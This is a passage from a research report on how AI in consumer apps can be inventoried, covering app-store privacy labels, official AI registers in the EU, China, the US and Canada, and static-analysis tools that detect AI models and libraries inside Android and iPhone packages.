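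All three teams used language models to read the policies, which introduces errors. Khatun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and measured a precision of 91.4% and a recall of 93.0% for statements about collection. Ferrari and colleagues checked 33 apps and measured 75% and 77%, so about a quarter of their 2,689 omissions are probably false alarms. But the tool also missed some omissions, and multiplying 2,689 by the precision and dividing by the recall gives an estimate of about 2,600 real ones. The total may therefore be roughly right even though many of the individual findings are wrong, which matters to a regulator who plans to act against a particular developer.

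#### Which document is wrong?

In most mismatches, the label leaves out something that the policy mentions. In the data from Khatun and colleagues, this happened in 23.7% of entries about collection, while the reverse happened in 9.5%. For sharing, the figures were 26.0% and 5.0%. Part of the gap in sharing comes from how the researchers treated policies that said only that the company "may share your information". They assumed that these companies shared every category they collected. The contrast between sharing and collection remained when they tried other assumptions.

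The pattern also appears outside English-language apps and Android. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of Spanish apps, found that developers report more kinds of data in their policies than in their labels. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, cites a study of 474,669 iPhone apps. Of those labeled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated some collection.

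A label may be accurate even if it doesn't match the policy, because lawyers may write a policy broadly to protect the company or to cover a website and several apps at once. Silva and colleagues found that 64.9% of the games in their collection reused a policy. When they pooled the labels of all the games that shared a policy and compared the pooled label with that policy, the labels' coverage of collected data rose by only about nine percentage points, so reuse explains some of the gap but not most of it.

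Silva and colleagues also looked for signs of access to sensitive data in the code of 4,538 games. Policies covered 66.8% of these potential accesses, and labels covered only 36.4%. The 63.6% missing from labels may not all be violations, because code that can read a phone's location may never run, and Google does not require a declaration if the data stays on the phone. The researchers also found many data types in policies with no trace in the code, which supports the view that policies list too many data types.

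Watching apps run gives more direct evidence. Silva and colleagues cite Arkalakis and colleagues, who ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and concluded that 81% misrepresented their data practices in their labels. They also cite Khandelwal and colleagues, who compared the Apple and Google labels of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores and found inconsistencies in 60%. The two versions of an app can differ, and so can the stores' definitions, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies.

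#### Why developers get the forms wrong

Some errors look like misunderstandings. Ferrari and colleagues found that approximate location was the data type most often missing, in 216 cases. They suggest that developers who record internet addresses do not realise that an address can reveal roughly where someone is. Developers could similarly leave AI out of a declaration if they add a document-scanning SDK without knowing that it contains a trained model.

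Khatun and colleagues also found that about 24% of 3,111 apps without a privacy policy link were labeled as sharing data but collecting none. This is possible under Google's definitions if one app passes data directly to another on the same phone, but the researchers consider misunderstanding or misreporting more likely.

Other gaps come from the rules themselves. Khatun and colleagues give the example of MX Player, a video app whose policy describes links with advertising and analytics services from Google and Facebook. If its developer treats all these companies as service providers, it can declare on the label that the app shares no data with third parties. Google's guidance does not allow developers to treat a company as a service provider if that company combines data from many apps to build advertising profiles. But the developer makes that judgement, and Google does not systematically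 verify it.

Khatun and colleagues recommend that Google automatically compare each app's label with its policy when the developer submits the app. They also want developers to name their analytics, advertising and other high-impact SDK partners in the form, even when those partners are service providers. If Google extended that list to AI providers, researchers could search the store for every app that declares a particular provider, though they would still miss apps whose developers build or run their own models.

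## What do official registers of AI systems record, and what do they miss?

For an official register of AI systems, an authority decides the scope and the questions, and organisations write their own entries. The entries therefore record declared use, like the answers on an app store's form. But an authority can often compel organisations to answer and can publish the answers in one place.

The EU's database of high-risk systems and China's list of generative AI services both cover products on sale to the public. But the best evidence of how fully organisations fill in a register comes from the lists governments keep of their own AI.

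### The EU database of high-risk systems

Registration under the EU's AI Act centres on Annex III, a list of sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, an online copy of the registration rule, three groups must register:

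- providers (organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name) whose system is high-risk under Annex III
- providers whose system falls in one of these areas but who have concluded that it is not high-risk
- public authorities that use a high-risk system, which must register that use.

Private companies that use a high-risk system do not have to register. If 500 employers buy the same recruitment software, the database will have one entry for the software and none for the employers, so it will be a poor guide to how many people are exposed to the software.

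The next table applies the rules to some hypothetical systems.

| System | Where the provider registers it |
|---|---|
| Lumenbook's photo captions | Nowhere |
| An app that ranks job applicants | EU database, public section |
| An app that only puts job applications into a standard layout, if its provider concludes that it is not high-risk | EU database, public section, on a shorter form |
| A system that identifies faces in video for the police | EU database, closed section |
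| A system that controls safety equipment on an electricity grid | A national register |
| A high-risk safety component of a medical device | Not in this database |

Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read the closed section, which covers law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

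The EU database is unlikely to be a useful inventory before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules. The rules that define "high-risk" now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the registration article, which formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but a provider probably does not have to register a high-risk system until the definition applies.

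Some older systems may never appear, because the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030.

The Omnibus also reduced what providers must disclose when they decide that their system is not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed to end registration for these systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers kept the duty but simplified the form, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the decision or list the countries where they sell the system. They must still document their full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. The public will be able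 to find the system but will have less information to judge whether the provider was right.

Nearly all ordinary consumer software will be outside the EU database because Annex III of the AI Act does not cover spam filters, photo editing, translation, shopping recommendations or general-purpose chatbots. A few consumer apps could be covered, such as a lending app that scores borrowers or a companion app that infers emotions from a user's face. There is no reliable estimate of what share of consumer apps these make up.

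The database also won't help regulators find banned apps. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers of these "nudification" apps don't have to register them and have good reason to avoid detection.

### China's filing list

China's register is already in use and covers more everyday software. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, gives the latest totals. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the national regulator. Another 955 apps or functions had registered with local regulators under a separate procedure for products that directly call a model already on the national list.

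| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps or functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In ten months, national filings rose by about two-thirds, while local registrations more than doubled. Apps that rely on another company's model therefore make up a growing share of entries. The list also includes AI that runs on the phone itself. Yicai reports seven such services among the July and August filings, and the Cyberspace Administration of China counted three more in September and October.

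The regulator also requires apps to display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, either prominently in the app or on its product details page. If Lumenbook used a relay server in China, a reader could use the number on its details page to identify whose model wrote the captions, even if its network traffic did not reveal this. A researcher could also collect these numbers to find every app that declares a particular model.

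The list is limited as a census. It covers only generative AI, and the duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, a description open to interpretation. Adding the two totals does not give a number of apps, because an entry may be a whole service or a single function.

The totals do not show how many services should have filed but didn't. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a government campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number of entries on both lists combined. The digest does not give the number that had failed to file, and some may have broken other rules, such as those on illegal content. Still, the figure suggests that China has far more AI products than the lists have entries.

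### What governments report about their own AI

Governments have kept registers of their own AI long enough for researchers to study how well the reporting works. An OECD survey found that 35 of 36 national governments used AI. Only three of the countries had a compulsory register of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 8,368 records from 72 countries, drawn from 14 national registers and two international collections. China is not among the 14 because Das and Guha could not find an official download of its data. The US inventory supplied 3,611 of the records and the Dutch register 1,507, together about 61% of the total.

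The registers used different forms, so Das and Guha sorted the questions into 23 comparable fields. Every register recorded each system's name and the organisation responsible, and most included a description and the type of technology. Questions about accountability were rare. Only the US form covered how people can appeal. Two registers covered risks (the Dutch and US), two the legal basis (the French and Dutch), and two external evaluation (the French and US).

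The US form covered 21 of the 23 fields, but average completion was only 54.9%. Argentina's form covered five fields and Singapore's eight, and both were 100% complete. If every question applied to every system, a typical US entry would still have answers in 11 or 12 fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one, so Argentina's higher completion rate does not make its register more informative. Completion rates also don't measure whether the answers are true.

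Record counts are also a poor measure of actual use because they include systems still in development. Such systems make up 44.6% of the US entries and 65.5% of the Colombian ones, while 91% of the Dutch entries describe systems in operation, so the countries' raw totals are not directly comparable.

### Two lists of the same country's AI

Das and Guha could compare the national register with an international collection for seven countries. They used names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions to find 490 possible matches, checked each by hand and confirmed 81. The table shows the five comparisons that produced matches.

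| Country | Records in national register | Records in international collection | Verified in both | Share of national records matched | Share of international records matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 26.8% | 73.8% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| US | 3,611 | 10 | 1 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

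The records for every country except the US come from Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection. The US records come from a collection by the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development. That collection also had two to four records each for Mexico, the UK and Uruguay, but none of them matched.

The two UK lists are almost the same size but have only six verified records in common. Das and Guha warn against concluding from this that the UK government left 129 systems off its register. One list might have a single entry for a department's chatbots where the other has three, or an agency might have renamed a system between the two reports. Translation and different update times can also hide a match. With no complete list to check against, nobody knows how many matches the researchers missed.

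The two sources may also cover different things. About 41% of the records in the European collection are pilots, which a national register may exclude. An unmatched record is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an omission. Any estimate of the true total based on the overlap between the sources is uncertain for the same reason.

The overlap figures are still good evidence that none of these registers is complete. Even in Norway, where the registers agreed most closely, about a quarter of the international records had no verified match in the national register, which was nearly three times as long.

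### Four layers of visibility

Das and Guha explain these gaps with a framework of four layers. A hypothetical tax office that uses AI to score tax returns for fraud shows how they work:

- *Institutional scope* determines which organisations and systems belong in the register. If it excludes pilots and the fraud model is still on trial, there will be no entry.
- *Schema affordances* are the kinds of information that the form has room for. If it has no question about appeals, the entry will not explain how a taxpayer can challenge a score.
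- *Reporting realisation* is how much of the form the organisation completes. The tax office might leave the appeals question blank.
- *Public representation* is the picture of government AI that results from the other three.

The framework is useful because each gap has a different remedy. A reminder to the tax office may fix an incomplete entry, but a missing question requires a change to the form, and an excluded system requires a change to the rules. A member of the public looking for appeal rights cannot tell the three gaps apart.

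### How entries change from year to year

A register can also lose information it once contained. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped clean and written over that still shows traces of the earlier text.

The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Over the same years the form went from 10 fields to 62 and then 36, and some of the changes affected what counted as an entry. In 2024, agencies reported common uses of commercial AI products, such as summarising long documents, as individual entries. In 2025, each agency instead reported them once, in a separate questionnaire, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The questionnaire did not cover what data each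 use involved or who oversaw it, so the AI products most like ordinary consumer software were reported in the least detail.

Systems are difficult to track from year to year because the inventory has no permanent identification numbers. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. The researchers had to match entries by title, description and agency. They matched 1,332 between 2024 and 2025, and did not assume that the unmatched systems were new or discontinued.

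Of the matched entries, 272 had been in the 2024 categories for AI that affects people's rights or safety. By 2025, agencies had moved 44 of these, about one in six, out of the equivalent "high-impact" category, which exempted them from questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Agencies labelled 28 of the 44 "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Another category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", required a justification. The Department of Justice used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries in that category.

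Some reclassifications may have been correct, since the definition had also changed. But agencies have an incentive to choose a lower classification because it means less paperwork, and a reader of the inventory usually can't tell whether the system, the definition or only the agency's judgement changed.

Changes in the answers were also concentrated in particular agencies. For four questions that the same systems had to answer in both 2024 and 2025, the Department of Justice accounted for 89% of the new answers and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 84% of the lost ones. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described in detail the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left those questions blank, although nothing in the inventory indicates that the system had changed.

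Fewer required answers were blank overall in 2025, and Veterans Affairs later completed its risk-management answers for most systems. But the consolidated public file did not distinguish pending answers from ones that agencies had failed to give. Das and colleagues also cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, which found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

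### Canada's first register

Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it. Only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies had entries. The others may have no AI, or they may not have reported it. A register that required organisations without AI to report "none" would show which.

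About 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and others gave only vague descriptions such as "internal documents". The entries usually explained what a system could do and how it would save time, but rarely covered how staff learn to use it, how often it makes mistakes, or when an employee may overrule it. For example, a reader could learn that an AI tool helps assess immigration cases, but not how an officer should handle a doubtful result.

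These omissions result partly from the form. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their Canadian study covers what the register records, not how people use the systems at work, so a missing account of training does not prove there was none. Canada plans a second register by the end of 2026. If it lacks permanent identifiers and a record of changes, it could have the same problems as the US inventory.

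Das and Guha co-authored all three studies of government registers, so the studies share some assumptions about what a good register should contain. Those assumptions affect the judgements about accountability more than the counts of blank fields and missing organisations.

### What carries over to consumer software

The government evidence suggests that the quality of a register of consumer apps would also depend heavily on the design of its questionnaire. A short list of clear questions would probably get more complete answers than a long one, and "Does this app use AI?" is easier to answer than a question about impact assessments. Self-classification would weaken any such register. A US agency can avoid questions by reclassifying a system, and a developer in China can avoid a store's labelling check by answering no.

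App stores have an advantage over the US inventory because they already give each app a permanent identifier and each release a version number. A store could therefore attach a dated AI declaration to every version, and researchers could follow changes without guessing which entries describe the same product.

The completion rates and overlap figures from government registers do not apply to app stores. Governments report on themselves, usually under a mandate, and an auditor can start from a known list of agencies and ask why one has not reported. App developers are far more numerous, often anonymous and often based in another country. Many have no compliance staff, and some can close one account and open another. Agencies leave much blank despite having legal duties and auditors, so developers without either would probably do worse on a similar form, although a store can refuse to publish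 an app until its developer answers.

Outsiders can check consumer apps much more easily than government systems, because anyone can download an app and compare its files with what the developer has declared. About 86% of the systems on Canada's register are for internal use, so the public cannot try them or examine their code.

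## How is AI found by examining an app's code and files?

Static analysis means examining an app's files and code without running the app. It can find AI that a developer has never declared, and researchers can automate it. One team has applied it to more than seven million Android apps. But it depends on recognisable traces of AI in the app package. Some apps use AI that leaves no trace there, and others contain AI code that they never use.

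### Opening an Android package

An Android package is a ZIP archive, so an analyst checking whether Lumenbook, the hypothetical photo app, contains AI starts by unpacking the app with a free tool such as Apktool.

Apktool can also translate the compiled code into text that shows the names of its packages, classes (units of code) and functions. Native libraries contain code compiled for the phone's processor, usually from C++. They are harder to translate back, but an analyst can search the ordinary text they contain. The assets include images, fonts and, in some apps, AI models.

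The next table gives examples of what the analyst might look for.

| Trace | Where it appears | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an AI library | Compiled code | "com.google.mlkit.vision.objects" | The app can detect objects in pictures with Google's ML Kit |
| Telltale string | Native library | "TF_AllocateTensor" | The app contains TensorFlow, Google's software for building and running models |
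| Model file | Assets | The letters "TFL3" near the start of the file | The app includes a model in the TensorFlow Lite format |
| Web address | Compiled code or native library | The address of OpenAI's programming interface | The app can send requests to OpenAI |

A file's contents are a better guide than its name to whether it holds an AI model. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google service for Android, every major program for running models on a phone reads files with distinctive features. For example, a TensorFlow Lite model has the characters "TFL3" starting at its fifth byte. If Lumenbook's developer renamed "captions.tflite" to "captions.dat", a search for those characters would find the model even though a search for file endings would miss it.

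None of these traces proves that the AI runs. A model file shows that the developer shipped AI, while a library name or web address shows only that the app can use it.

### Early detection tools

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) published an early study of this kind, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*. In 2018 they collected the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 Google Play categories, 16,500 in total. Their tool, DL Sniffer, looked for 16 frameworks (ready-made software for building or running models) by searching for telltale strings in native libraries and class names in compiled code. To find AI code that developers had written themselves, it also searched for general terms such as "neural network" and "convolution", and the researchers checked the results by hand.

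Deep learning appeared in 211 of the apps examined, or 1.3%. These apps accounted for 11.9% of all downloads in the set, so the share of apps greatly understated people's exposure. Of the 211 apps, 34 used none of the known frameworks, so a search for framework signatures alone would have missed them.

The models themselves were harder to find. Xu and colleagues extracted model files from only 71 of the 211 apps. They suggest that the models in the other apps were well hidden or were downloaded while the app was running. An inventory based only on readable model files would have found about a third of the 211 apps.

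In 2021, Almeida and colleagues went further with gaugeNN, a tool that extracts models from apps and tests them. It compares each file with 69 known formats and checks the contents for markers such as "TFL3". It then runs the models on real phones to measure their speed and energy use. A successful run is strong evidence that a file is a working model, but not that the app uses it.

The researchers found AI libraries in 377 of 16,653 apps (2.3%) and extracted models from 342 of them. The other 35 apps disguised or encrypted their models, or downloaded them later. The rise from 1.3% to 2.3% is one of the fairer comparisons over time, because both teams took up to 500 top free apps per category and gaugeNN used DL Sniffer's method for native libraries. For cloud AI, gaugeNN detected only Google and Amazon services, so it would not have counted a call to OpenAI.

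AI Discriminator, first described in the preprint *AI-driven Mobile Apps* (2022), examined far more apps but used a simpler rule. Li and colleagues compiled a dictionary of AI terms from earlier papers and from the source code of AI frameworks. Their tool unpacks each app, searches every file and flags the app if it finds at least one of these terms. It ran for two months on 7,259,232 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, and flagged 56,682 (0.8%).

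The team tested the tool on 450 apps, half of which used AI. It flagged 188 of the 225 AI apps and none of the others, which gives a recall of 84% and a precision of 100%. Most of the 37 misses occurred because the researchers were cautious about what they included in the dictionary. For example, they left out the file ending ".prototxt" because files with that ending often describe a model but can also hold ordinary settings.

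The tool's perfect score on 225 non-AI apps is limited evidence that the apps it flagged in the full run contain AI, because AI was much rarer among those seven million apps than in the test. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-AI apps, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on the 225. In the full run, it would wrongly flag about 36,000 apps, well over half of all the apps it flagged.

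A later check suggests that the true error rate was much lower. Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of 382 of the 56,682 apps and found AI components in 378. But their tool also relies mainly on names, so the two tools could share some errors.

Detection can also find AI that store listings don't mention. In these results, Finance had the highest share of detected AI apps, at 7.3%, followed by Photography at 4.8%. In Obelisk Club's count of AI words in App Store listings, Finance was far behind graphics and photo apps. One likely reason is that financial apps use models for routine jobs that banks have little reason to advertise as AI. Almeida and colleagues found many that read bank cards or identity documents. The counts cover different stores and years, so the contrast is only suggestive.

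### How LLMAID uses a language model

A keyword tool misses any library whose name is not in its dictionary. LLMAID, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2025, instead uses a language model to judge what each name means. It has four stages:

1. *Extraction.* LLMAID unpacks the app and collects candidate components, including code packages, programming interfaces, web requests and model files. It discards the standard Java and Android code that appears in almost every app.
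2. *Lookup.* It compares the candidates with two lists from earlier runs, one of known AI components and one of known non-AI components. This saves time because many apps share the same libraries.
3. *Analysis.* It sends the remaining names to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, in groups of three. One prompt asks what each component does. A second asks whether that counts as AI, and why.
4. *Summary.* The language model writes a short report on the app's AI functions.

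For example, the component name "nlp.WordPieceModelPB" contains no obvious AI keyword. GPT-3.5-turbo described it as a library that splits text into tokens with the WordPiece algorithm, which is a step in preparing text for a language model.

When the researchers asked first whether a component was AI and then what it did, instead of the reverse, the average time per app fell from 639 seconds to 227. LLMAID also found fewer AI components in the 382 test apps, 2,192 instead of 2,859, but it flagged almost as many apps, 371 instead of 378. The faster version would therefore suit a census of apps, while the slower one is better for listing all the AI components in an app. Even at the faster speed, a single machine would need more than 16 years to process the 2.3 million apps that the researchers found on Google Play, although many machines could share the work.

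For components, LLMAID had a precision of 98.05% and a recall of 93.31% on the 382 test apps. Both were slightly lower on a newer set of apps, at 97.32% and 91.01%. These are good results for a model that was already old in 2025, but they cover only the components that LLMAID extracted.

### Did LLMAID find twice as many AI apps?

The newer set contained 3,819 apps from 2019 to 2023. LLMAID flagged 1,366 of them as AI apps and AI Discriminator flagged 603.

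LLMAID therefore found about 2.3 times as many apps as AI Discriminator, the older tool. That is an increase of 127%, but the paper's abstract gives 242%. The paper is also inconsistent about AI Discriminator's total. One table gives 603 apps, but another lists 546 that both tools flagged and nine that only AI Discriminator flagged, which makes 555. With that total, LLMAID found about 2.5 times as many.

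Most of the additional apps seem to contain AI. LLMAID flagged 820 apps that AI Discriminator did not. The researchers examined a random sample of 86 with a tool that reconstructs readable code, and confirmed that 83 of them (97%) contained AI components. In some, the developer had put the calls to OpenAI in a native library, which AI Discriminator's rules did not cover. The check did not show whether the AI components ever ran on people's phones.

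The results of the four tools should not be read as a trend, because they examined such different populations.

| Tool | Apps examined | Apps flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL Sniffer | 16,500 popular apps from 2018 | 211 | 1.3% |
| gaugeNN | 16,653 popular apps from 2021 | 377 | 2.3% |
| AI Discriminator | 7,259,232 archived apps | 56,682 | 0.8% |
| LLMAID | 3,819 apps with descriptions that suggested AI | 1,366 | 35.8% |

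LLMAID's share is so high because Liu and colleagues selected apps whose descriptions suggested AI before using LLMAID to examine them. They searched the descriptions of the 2.3 million apps on Google Play for AI terms, then used ChatGPT to judge whether each remaining description really suggested an AI feature. This left 15,517 apps, less than 1% of the store, and the 3,819 were a sample of the more recent ones.

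The study cannot measure undeclared AI because it included only apps whose descriptions mention AI. To estimate how many other apps use AI, researchers would have to run LLMAID on a random sample of apps whose descriptions do not mention it.

A smaller study, *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025), shows that searching code can find apps that searching descriptions misses. The researchers looked on GitHub for open-source Android apps that use language models. They first searched project names, descriptions and discussions, and found 132 apps. They then searched the code of a separate collection of Android projects and found 46 apps, of which 17, more than a third, had not turned up in the first search.

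The code search also produced many false matches. The keywords included "falcon", "orca" and "palm", which are names of language models but also ordinary words. Even after the researchers narrowed the search, 1,151 projects matched, and only 46 (4%) used a language model. At least half of the 149 apps in the final collection had a single contributor, so the results may not apply to commercial apps.

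### Apps that advertise AI but show no trace of it

LLMAID found no AI component in 2,453 of the 3,819 apps, or 64%, even though all of their descriptions suggested AI. This is not a rate of false advertising, because there are several possible reasons for each blank result:

- The app has no AI, because the developer exaggerated or ChatGPT misread the description.
- The AI runs on the developer's own server, or the app reaches an AI provider through a relay server.
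- The app uses a system-provided model.
- The AI is in an optional part of the app that the phone downloads later.
- The developer has disguised the names that LLMAID relies on.
- GPT-3.5-turbo failed to recognise an AI component.

The last of these probably explains few cases. LLMAID missed about 9% of AI components in the newer apps, but it flags an app if it recognises just one, so it would usually still count an app with several.

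Liu and colleagues suggest optional downloads as a possible reason, since they did not have the parts of an app that Google Play delivers later. But in 2021, Almeida and colleagues downloaded all the companion files for the apps they studied and found no models outside the main packages. Unless developers have since changed how they package models, optional model files can account for only a small part of the 64%.

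False claims and remote AI are more promising explanations. Among the iPhone apps that Gao and colleagues tested, many showed no working AI feature and many others used relay servers. But those apps came from a different store, so we can't use their proportions to estimate how many of the 2,453 each explanation accounts for.

### Disguised names

Many developers obfuscate their code, making it hard to read, usually to stop rivals from copying it. The most common technique replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. A class called "ImageCaptionModel" might become "a.b.c", which neither a keyword dictionary nor a language model could identify as AI from the name alone.

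Renaming is common because Android's standard development software makes it easy by including R8, the default tool for the job. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) examined 548,967 apps and classed about 66% of those from 2023 as obfuscated. The share was 92.5% among the 1,000 most popular apps in the study's newer collection. Nearly all of the obfuscated apps used renaming, so name-based detection may work worst on the most popular apps.

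The exact figures are in dispute. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier study's detector on its own benchmark, and the detector wrongly classed 90% of the unobfuscated apps as obfuscated. The benchmark was built from only ten apps, so that percentage is very uncertain, but the result suggests the earlier totals could be too high.

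The same team used a newer language model, GPT-5-mini, to examine 1,000 Google Play apps from 2026 and classed 72% as obfuscated. A stricter threshold for counting an app as obfuscated reduced that share to 51%. The team checked 88 apps by hand and measured a precision of 82% and a recall of 96% at the original threshold. Correcting the 72% for these errors gives about 60%, so most apps probably have at least some disguised code.

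R8's renaming affects compiled Java and Kotlin code but leaves web addresses, native libraries and model files unchanged. Lumenbook's captioning code could become unreadable while the address of its AI provider remained in plain text. Some developers go further and encrypt the text strings in their code, which hides addresses as well. Others use reflection, where the app chooses which function to call only while it is running, so an analyst can't follow the call in the code.

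Liu and colleagues tried two tools for reversing obfuscation, but neither worked satisfactorily. They argue that enough readable code remains for LLMAID to work. In the apps they measured, the median share of disguised names was about 12% for code files and 20% for folders. But these apps came from AI Discriminator's collection, so each had at least one AI term that a keyword search could recognise. The collection left out apps that had disguised all their AI, so these figures understate how often names are disguised.

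Language models may eventually recognise AI from what the code does, even without readable names. The survey *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026) describes their use in static analysis of mobile apps as limited so far but promising. Until then, an inventory could report heavily obfuscated apps separately as "could not tell". If it counts them as apps without AI, its total will be too low, and the error will be largest where obfuscation is most common.

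### Models that arrive later or cannot be read

An app can also download its model after installation. This keeps the package small and lets the developer replace the model without updating the app. gaugeNN can examine extra files that Google Play delivers, but not files from the developer's own server.

When an app downloads its model after installation, an analyst may still find the library that runs the model, if that library is in the original package. The analyst can also examine the phone's files once the download has finished. *Breaking SafetyCore* describes finding a TensorFlow Lite model, identified by the letters "TFL3", among the files that Google's SafetyCore service had downloaded. This method is slower than unpacking an archive because someone must install the software and trigger the download.

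Encryption causes a similar problem for models inside the package. Of the 120 models whose protection Xu and colleagues could determine, 23 (19%) were encrypted, including some in formats that the developers had altered. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such models, cites a later study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. The study's success rate for extracting models from packages was about 49%.

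These obstacles affect a count of models more than a count of apps. If Lumenbook encrypts its model but leaves TensorFlow Lite visible, the analyst can still flag the app, but they cannot tell what the model does or whether other apps use the same one. This limitation matters most to an investigator tracing a faulty model.

### Library code that never runs

The errors so far make a count too low, but unused code can make it too high. *XtraLibD* (2022), which presents a tool for finding unused libraries, cites an estimate that 60% of an app's code comes from outside libraries. Developers often leave a library in an app after they stop using it. Suppose Lumenbook's developer removed the button for its barcode scanner but kept the AI library the scanner used. A search for AI libraries would still flag the app.

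*Shelving it rather than Ditching it* (2025) reports considerable unused code in Android apps, in both native libraries and ordinary compiled code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DL Sniffer would wrongly flag an app that contains a framework but never uses it. They planned to add a check on whether the app could reach the framework's functions.

*Scalable Online Vetting of Android Apps for Measuring Declared SDK Versions* (2019) describes a tool that checks whether code in an Android app is used. Android apps must register their main components, such as screens and background services. The tool starts from these components and treats a class as unused if it does not belong to any of them. Before it reports a function call, it searches the code again for something that triggers the call.

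Checking whether an app's code contains a route to an AI function can remove false alarms, but it can also cause the tool to miss AI that the app does use. If an app uses reflection, the tool may find no route to an AI function that runs every day. Finding a route also doesn't mean that anyone uses the function, since the feature may be open only to paying subscribers or switched off by a setting on the developer's server.

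R8 removes unused code from some apps and renames what remains. An app processed with R8 is therefore less likely to contain an abandoned AI library, but the AI code it does use is harder to recognise.

### AI on a server

Static analysis can detect cloud AI if the app contacts a known provider directly. Of the 149 open-source apps that Hau and colleagues studied, 132 called the programming interfaces of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and these calls were visible in the source code. Other apps called a language model on a back-end server or displayed an AI company's website inside the app.

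If an app reaches an AI model through the developer's back-end server, the only web address in the package may be the developer's own. The analyst could still find a clue elsewhere in the package, such as a function called "generateCaption", but renaming the function would remove that clue. A stronger language model would not help LLMAID here, because the evidence is on a server that the analyst cannot examine.

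### iPhone packages

Researchers have studied iPhone apps much less, partly because the packages are harder to obtain. Apple also encrypts the program inside each package, but model files are usually separate from the program, so an analyst can search for them without reading the code.

In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues looked for AI models in the files of 2,907 apps they had collected by September 2022. They searched the app packages for file extensions used by 15 frameworks, then loaded each candidate model and tested it on random data. They found 1,883 working models in 334 of the apps (11.5%).

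That percentage is too high for popular iPhone apps in general, because the researchers chose some of the apps for their likely use of AI. The three groups had very different results:

| How the apps were chosen | Apps | Apps with models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated free apps | 2,312 | 190 | 8.2% |
| Searches for functions that often use AI | 205 | 40 | 19.5% |
| iPhone versions of Android apps that contained models | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |

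The last row covers 390 apps whose Android packages all contained a model. Hu and colleagues found models in only about a quarter of the iPhone versions. They report that developers regularly use different frameworks and models on the two systems. Some iPhone versions may also rely on functions that Apple supplies with the phone, which leave no model file in the app. An inventory of one store is therefore a poor substitute for an inventory of the other, even when the apps have the same names.

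An analyst still needs a jailbroken phone to decrypt an iPhone app's program and find the library names and web addresses in it. Without decryption, an analyst can count the apps that include readable model files but will miss most of those that use only cloud AI. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) notes that automatically extracting Apple's own models also requires either a jailbroken device or the files Apple uses to install the operating system.

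## What does an app's network traffic reveal?

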